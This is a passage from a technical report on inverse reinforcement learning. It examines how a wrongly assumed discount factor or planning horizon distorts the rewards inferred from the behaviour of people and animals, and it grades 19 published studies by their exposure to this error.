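The paper gives both 0 and 0.1 for the most impatient expert in the second environment. The algorithm always ranked the experts correctly by patience, but most of its estimates were too high. It estimated a planning horizon of more than 5 steps for an expert whose horizon was 2. The researchers explain that the algorithm accepts an approximate match to the experts' behaviour, which allows combinations that an exact match would exclude. The results therefore support conclusions about which expert is more patient, but not about how patient each one is.

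All of this depends on the experts sharing a reward. If one physician takes patients off a ventilator earlier because of a different view of the risks, the algorithm will wrongly attribute the difference to impatience.

### Learning the whole planner

Shah and colleagues used a neural network to try to learn the demonstrator's entire method of planning, so that they would not have to assume a particular bias. Their demonstrators navigated 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised cells. Some planned only a few steps ahead, while others discounted hyperbolically or misjudged the chance of slipping. Each type came in a noisy and a noise-free version.

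One version of the method trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. The other version, which had no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. The researchers also tested an exact planner that assumed no bias. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would earn by planning with each inferred reward.

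| Demonstrator | Exact planner, no bias assumed | Learned planner, some rewards known | Learned planner, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Short horizon | 87.5% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Noisily optimal | 8.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Short horizon with noise | 83.4% | 95.6% | 91.9% |
| Average of all 12 types | 71.9% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. This is true for the noise-free demonstrators. When the demonstrator had a short horizon, an exact planner with the wrong horizon did better than an approximate planner that could learn the right one. But when the demonstrator was noisy, the learned planners usually did better, and much better on average. An analyst should therefore check the planner's accuracy as well as its assumed horizon, and be cautious about applying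 the paper's conclusion to real people, whose choices are noisy.

The method without known rewards depended on first training on an optimal planner. When the researchers left out this training, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. This shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice, because without the training nothing favoured a sensible combination of planner and reward over an absurd one.

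Few analysts have thousands of tasks with known rewards, but estimating a single discount factor takes far fewer. An analyst could pay people known amounts at different delays, estimate their discount factor, and use it to interpret their other choices. Shah and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people plan the same way across variations of one task, but expect biases to differ between tasks. The planning depths that Kim and colleagues inferred also changed with the situation, so the paid task should resemble the one of interest.

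### Telling a mismatch from a missing feature

An analyst who has already inferred a reward can start by refitting it over a range of discount factors or cutoffs. For small changes, Lau's sensitivity method estimates the effect on the weights without refitting. If the weights hardly change across all plausible values, a mismatch cannot have distorted them much, and a missing feature is a more likely explanation for any strange result. If they change a lot, the conclusions depend on the horizon, but this test doesn't show which horizon is right.

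The quality of the fit can help estimate the expert's discount factor if it clearly peaks at one value. However, a missing feature can create a false peak, because a wrong discount factor may compensate for the missing feature. Cross-validation has the same weakness, and in the grid experiments it favoured discount factors below the expert's even though no feature was missing.

A more specific test is to keep γ_L fixed and estimate a separate weight for the same reward at each delay. If the learner assumes 0.9, the inferred weight of the worker's payment is 3.2 after 5 steps, 13.5 after 20 and about 90 after 40, although the true weight is always 2. The inferred weight grows by 10 per cent with each step of delay, which is the ratio of 0.99 to 0.9, so the analyst can calculate the right discount factor from the growth rate. Weights that fall steadily with delay would mean that the learner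 is too patient. If the worker discounts hyperbolically, the growth rate itself changes with the delay. A missing feature, such as how tiring each chore is, could also make the weights differ, but there is no general reason for them to grow by the same percentage at every step.

The analyst can also change a delay and compare the new behaviour with predictions made beforehand. Suppose the university postpones the student's degree from 20 weeks away to 100. At a weekly discount factor of 0.99, the degree's present value falls from 82 to 37 per cent of its full value, so a student who studies for the degree should study less. A learner that has inferred a love of studying predicts no change. If the student studies less, the learner has mistaken the pull of the future degree for enjoyment of studying. If the postponement has no effect but the student stops studying when a friend moves away,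 the learner probably lacked a feature for company.

To check the planner, the analyst can infer the reward in a small part of the environment, such as one district of a road network, with both the usual planner and an exact one. Both should use the same data, features and discount factor. If the inferred weights differ, the cutoff or another approximation in the usual planner is distorting them. If they agree, the approximation is harmless in that district, although both planners may still have the wrong discount factor. The district has to be large enough to contain the delayed rewards. Otherwise, the exact planner needs an estimate of what lies beyond the boundary, and an error in that estimate can distort its weights too.

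Sometimes a mismatch and a missing feature produce the same behaviour. A commuter may choose certain streets because they lead home or because they are pleasant, and if the pleasant streets are always the ones nearest home, records of the journey home can't separate the two motives. The artifact in R_L is the same kind of reward, given for being close to something valuable. Trips from the same streets to other destinations will help separate the motives, but more trips home won't, whatever horizon the learner uses.

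The test that compares weights across delays can fail in a similar way. If employers pay late mainly for prestigious jobs, and the learner has no feature for prestige, the weight on payment will rise with delay even if the discount factor is right. With only two or three delays and noisy estimates, the analyst can't tell this rise from one caused by a mismatch. To separate the two causes, the analyst can vary the delay among jobs of equal prestige, or prestige among jobs with equal delays. The learner may have both a missing feature and a mismatch, so after correcting either one, the analyst should infer the weights again and repeat the test.

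## How often published reward inferences carry the artifact

Nobody seems to have counted how many published reward inferences contain a mismatch artifact. Researchers' accounts of their own practice suggest that most choose a discount factor or cutoff without checking how far ahead their demonstrators planned. That makes an artifact possible, but very few studies have enough evidence to show whether one is there.

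### Exposed, sensitive and demonstrated

An inference is exposed if the researchers chose the learner's horizon without evidence about the demonstrators, and the rewards arrive after different delays. An exposed inference is also sensitive if refitting at another plausible horizon changes the weights enough to affect the conclusions. The artifact is demonstrated only if independent evidence of how far ahead the demonstrators planned shows that the learner's horizon is wrong.

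Suppose an analyst fits the student's evenings with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 because an earlier paper used that value. The inferred love of studying is then exposed to the artifact. It is also sensitive if it disappears when the analyst refits the record at 0.99. The artifact is demonstrated if, in addition, the student's choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later indicate a factor of about 0.99.

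Exposure to the artifact is easy to check, because the discount factor is usually in a paper's methods section. Testing for sensitivity requires refitting the model or using Lau's shortcut, and demonstrating the artifact requires data that most studies lack. Yao and colleagues had such data only because the phone company offered new price plans to a random selection of its customers.

In *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Schiraldi and Levy (2020) prove that an analyst can sometimes infer the discount factor from ordinary choices, but only if people's options, or how much they like them, depend on what happened at least two periods earlier. They show that a switching cost that depends only on the previous choice, which many economic models include, isn't enough.

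Even a direct measure of patience may not identify the right discount factor. The volunteers in both of Kim and colleagues' tasks also completed a delay-discounting test, but the learner used a discount factor of 0.99 for all of them. In such tests, people usually choose between sums of money that arrive days or months apart, so the results are little guide to how someone weighs the next few seconds of traffic.

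### What researchers usually assume

The closest thing to a count in machine learning comes from Xu and colleagues, who cite 17 IRL papers that treat the demonstrator's discount factor or horizon as known, three that shorten the horizon to save computation, and two that learn the discount factor from data. They chose these 22 papers as background to their own work, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the field.

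The 17 papers also include Ng and Russell's original formulation of IRL and a theoretical paper by Metelli and colleagues. Taking the discount factor as known is harmless in a theorem, or in a simulation where the researchers set it themselves, but it can produce the artifact when someone applies the same algorithm to people or animals.

The economists Abbring and Daljord write that empirical researchers in their field usually either fix the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95, or make ad hoc assumptions about the form of the reward that allow them to estimate it. Schiraldi and Levy say much the same and name 12 papers as examples, but don't say which papers follow which practice. Komarova and colleagues write that most empirical studies assume a discount factor "without any formal justification".

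All of these economists were proposing ways to estimate the discount factor, so they had a reason to emphasise how rarely others estimate it. But Rawat and Rust, who surveyed both fields, also report that researchers often treat the discount factor as known.

According to Lau, economists usually take fixed discount factors from related papers, use a relevant rate of return, or pick some number above 0.9. A rate of return is reasonable evidence about the discount factor of a firm that borrows and invests at that rate, but weak evidence about a shopper's. Taking a number from a related paper adds no evidence unless that paper had evidence for it.

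Some economists repeat their estimation at a few nearby discount factors. Lau names three papers that did this, published between 2015 and 2017, and notes that the estimates in such checks usually move steadily in one direction. These checks can reveal sensitivity, but only over a narrow range. Trying 0.93 and 0.97 around a central value of 0.95 would not show what happens if the true value is 0.7.

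Some studies estimate the discount factor instead of fixing it. Komarova and colleagues estimated it for American cement firms, together with the firms' operating costs and 25 costs of entering, leaving or changing capacity. Zheng (2023) inferred the discount factor and rewards jointly from animal behaviour in a master's thesis, *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Nineteen published inferences

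The table below covers 19 inferences whose discount factor or cutoff is documented. Fourteen come from a list that Yao and colleagues compiled to illustrate how economists handle the discount factor. The other five are Yao and colleagues' own mobile-phone study, the study of Chinese marriages that Lau re-examined, the Google Maps system, Kim and colleagues' two tasks, and *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), which infers what people care about when they drive small vehicles in pairs.

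The list was chosen to illustrate several approaches, not sampled at random, so the shares in it do not estimate how common the artifact is. Estimated discount factors are probably more common in the list than in ordinary practice. The number in brackets is the value of a reward of 1 delayed by a year.

| Choices studied | Discount factor or cutoff | How the researchers chose it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
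| Replacing bus engines, 1987 | 0.9999 per month (0.999) | Fixed, then compared with 0 | Sensitive |
| Laundry detergent, 1996 | 0.995 per week (0.77) | Fixed | Exposed |
| Golf, 2006 | 0.99 per day (0.03) | Fixed | Exposed |
| Personal computers, 2009 | 0.98 per month (0.78) | Fixed | Exposed |
| Camcorders, 2010 | 1 per minute (1) | Fixed | Exposed |
| Video game consoles, 2010 | 0.9 per month (0.28) | Fixed | Exposed |
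| Razors and blades, 2010 | 0.998 per week (0.90) | Fixed | Exposed |
| Marriage in China, 2023 | 0.95 | Fixed | Sensitive |
| Routes in Google Maps, 2023 | No discounting, with a tail value that reaches the destination | Fixed, with several limits on noisy planning | Exposed |
| Crossing roads and overtaking, 2026 | 0.99 per step, with learned tail values | Fixed, with several cutoffs | Exposed |
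| Driving side by side, 2026 | Three-second cutoff | Fixed | Exposed |
| Having children or being sterilised, 1993 | 0.65 per year (0.65) | Estimated | Not exposed |
| Yogurt, 2003 | 0.98 per week (0.35) | Estimated | Not exposed |
| Online groceries, 2010 | 0.974 per week (0.25) | Estimated | Not exposed |
| Sales staff's effort, 2010 | 0.95 per month (0.54) | Estimated | Not exposed |
| Mammograms, 2010 | 0.72 or 0.80 per two years (0.85 or 0.89) | Estimated | Not exposed |
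| Video games, 2010 | 0.885 per week (0.002) | Estimated | Not exposed |
| High-definition disc players, 2010 | 0.7 per year (0.70) | Estimated from survey answers | Not exposed |
| Mobile-phone calls, 2012 | 0.90 per week (0.004) | Estimated | Not exposed |

Eleven of the 19 inferences are exposed. Two of these, the ones about bus engines and Chinese marriages, are also known to be sensitive. Some of the other nine may be sensitive too, although Kim and colleagues found only small differences when they compared the rewards from two planners.

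None of the 19 has been shown to carry the artifact. The mobile-phone study comes closest, because Yao and colleagues showed that the conventional weekly discount factor of 0.995 distorts the price coefficient. They calculated that a customer with that factor would give up a minute of calls at the start of the month for a minute and one second at the end, while the actual customers would have wanted about a minute and a half. But they fitted the model at 0.995 only to show the error, and they based their own conclusions on the discount factor they estimated.

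In the bus engine study, the manager's account of his habits fits the published reward weights better than those inferred by assuming he was short-sighted, but it is too imprecise to confirm the exact discount factor.

An estimated discount factor isn't always informative. The estimate of 0.65 in the sterilisation study has a standard error of 0.68, so it is compatible with any value between 0 and 1. For yogurt, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.94 to above 1, so the shoppers' planning horizon could be anywhere from 17 weeks to unlimited.

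The table and the statements about practice suggest that exposure is common, and probably the norm, in both fields. Nobody can yet say what share of exposed inferences have seriously wrong weights. In most of the refits that economists have reported, the weights changed, but researchers may be more likely to publish a refit when they expect a difference.

### Which way the usual mismatch goes

The fixed discount factors in the table differ widely once they are converted to the same period. A reward a year away keeps 3 per cent of its value in the golf study and nearly all of it in the bus study. This is partly because the planning horizon set by a conventional value such as 0.99 depends on the length of the model's time step. The horizon is 100 days for the golfers but only 20 seconds in Kim and colleagues' highway task, where each step lasts a fifth of a second.

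Five of the seven fixed values in Yao and colleagues' list imply that a reward delayed by a year is worth more than three quarters as much to people as an immediate one. Seven of the eight estimated values imply 70 per cent or less. The studies cover different products and people, and estimates of impatience can reflect inattention or other errors in the model. But if the estimates are roughly right, economists more often assume too much patience than too little.

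Machine learning researchers who shorten the horizon to save computing time risk the opposite error, inflating distant rewards instead of shrinking them. A survey that recorded only whether the two horizons differ would count both errors together.

### How far two of the weights could be off

The study of video game consoles illustrates the error when a learner discounts future rewards more steeply than the buyers do. A buyer pays for the console upfront and then enjoys it for years. Suppose that buyers use a console for three years and keep 70 per cent of a reward's value after a year, as the Americans surveyed about disc players did on average. A benefit of 1 a month is then worth 22.4 in total to them, but only 9.8 to a learner with a monthly discount factor of 0.9. To explain the same purchases, the learner must overstate the monthly benefit relative to the price by a factor of about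 2.3. A single game released a year after the purchase would get 2.5 times its true weight.

The economist Jean-Pierre Dubé was the lead author of both the console study and the disc-player survey. The console study implies that a reward delayed by a year keeps 28 per cent of its value for people, compared with 70 per cent in the survey, so even closely related studies of similar products can rest on very different assumptions about patience.

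The study of laundry detergent could be wrong in the other direction. Suppose a household tries an unfamiliar brand today because doing so may help it choose better in eight weeks. Under the study's weekly discount factor of 0.995, that later benefit is worth 96 per cent of its undiscounted value today. If the household is as impatient as the mobile-phone customers, the figure is only 43 per cent, and the learner would infer a weight for the benefit that is 45 per cent of the true one.

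Both calculations use a discount factor taken from people who were choosing something else, and both hold every other weight fixed, although the other weights changed in Rust's refit of the bus records. The figures therefore show how large an error is plausible, and refitting the original data could give a smaller or larger one.

### Rewards that researchers read as drives and goals

Three recent studies of mice interpret the rewards they infer as what drives the animals. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) represents the animal's action values as a combination of recurring patterns. It then subtracts γ times the expected value of the next state from these values to obtain the reward, and presents the result as insight into the internal factors behind the animal's decisions.

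That reward depends directly on the discount factor. If one path leads to a place whose value is 2 units higher than where the other path leads, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the inferred reward for taking the better path, relative to the other, by 0.18. Anyone with the fitted action values can easily check this sensitivity by repeating the subtraction at another discount factor.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) analyses ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. One end point supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. The model divides each mouse's behaviour into periods with different intentions and relates those intentions to known biological drives.

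The 90-second wait could produce an artifact. If a mouse lingers near the water after drinking, a learner whose horizon is shorter than the wait can't attribute this to the next drink. It has to assign some reward to the nearby corridors, which could look like a preference for exploring them. The model does learn how much of a mouse's past affects its current intention, but that is different from how far ahead the mouse plans.

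Some of the study's results don't depend on the horizon. For each intention, the study maps the preferred action at every place and how strongly that action dominates the others. These maps describe behaviour, so they can be accurate at any discount factor that fits the data. A claim that the mouse values a place for its own sake would need evidence about the horizon.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards for mice wandering an arena where nobody has placed a reward, and compares those rewards with dopamine recordings, an outside check that most studies lack. The rewards from ordinary IRL correlated moderately with dopamine, and those from the new method, which infers a distribution of rewards for each action, correlated more strongly.

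That agreement is good evidence that the inferred reward reflects something real in the animal, but weaker evidence that the reward is free of the artifact. In a widely held theory, dopamine signals the difference between what an animal expected and what it now expects, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Both this signal and the artifact include the value of the next state, so a mismatched reward could correlate well with dopamine partly because of its error.

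*Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension* infers what intensive care doctors try to achieve when they treat dangerously low blood pressure. A clinical expert who reviewed the inferred reward confirmed some parts, including features he might not have thought to list, but thought other parts might be artifacts.

Expert review helps catch implausible weights, but a mismatch artifact can look plausible. Doctors raise a patient's blood pressure largely to prevent later organ damage. An inference method with a horizon of only an hour or two would assign reward to the blood pressure reading itself, and an expert might well accept this because doctors do watch that reading closely. The error would matter if a new drug raised blood pressure without protecting the organs.

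Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction and pay for some episodes. Readers may continue through a weak episode to reach later ones. To separate this motive from enjoyment of the current episode, Lee and colleagues assume that giving up on a series has a reward of zero. They must still choose a discount factor.

The choice affects the business advice such a study can give. Lee and colleagues recommend charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. If their learner were more short-sighted than the readers, the rewards it inferred for weak episodes would include some of the appeal of later ones. It would then underestimate how many readers would give up early if the publisher charged for the later episodes they were looking forward to.

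### A three-second fit that its researchers corrected

In the study of side-by-side driving, the researchers noticed a related problem themselves. For each recorded moment, their program generates candidate movements for the next three seconds and treats the one closest to what the driver did as the driver's choice. It then finds the weights that make these choices most probable. The typical choice has a probability of 3.5 per cent under the fitted weights, compared with 2.3 per cent with equal weights and 0.8 per cent by chance.

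A driver's choice depends on what the partner's vehicle does next, and a poor prediction of this could distort the inferred preferences. To avoid this, the researchers used the partner's recorded movements rather than predicted ones, so that the weights would "describe the drivers' preferences". The three-second limit could also distort the weights, and using recorded movements doesn't prevent that.

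The researchers found that a fit to single moments misses effects that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles repeatedly swapping sides or spinning on the spot. They therefore changed several of the weights before using them to control a vehicle. The short window was only part of the problem. The recorded drivers were almost always at cruising speed, so the data provide little information about stopping and starting. Treating the fitted weights as the drivers' values would overlook both limitations.

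### Where exposure does little harm

The camcorder study assumes no discounting, but it measures time in minutes. Even the impatient mobile-phone customers would discount a reward by only 0.06 per cent over an hour, so almost any realistic discount factor would give the same weights as long as the choices concern what a shopper does within one session.

Golf is a less extreme case. The error from a daily discount factor of 0.99 depends on the delays that matter in the model, even though the factor looks absurd over a year. If golfers value a reward a year away at 70 per cent of an immediate one, the learner overstates a reward a week away by 7 per cent and one a month away by 31 per cent. If playing today mainly affects how much someone wants to play next week, the inferred weights are nearly right.

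Researchers can also avoid the problem by inferring something other than the reward. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the reward is known in advance (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and the analysts infer what the servers believe about their chances. They estimate no reward weight that the horizon could distort, and a game lasts only minutes. Rawat and Rust also cite proofs that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward that fits the data.

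A good tail value also keeps the artifact out of the inferred weights, as in the Google Maps system. Rawat and Rust believe this system is the largest published real-world application of IRL, with 110 million trips in its data. Counting papers could therefore misrepresent how many people the artifact affects.

Much of the work on driving infers rewards only to imitate people. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) calls its inferred reward a surrogate and uses it to predict what other drivers will do. *HAD-Gen* (2025) infers reward weights so that simulated traffic behaves like human traffic. An artifact in these rewards does little harm unless the simulated roads change how long drivers wait for a benefit, for example by putting their exit much further away than in the recordings.
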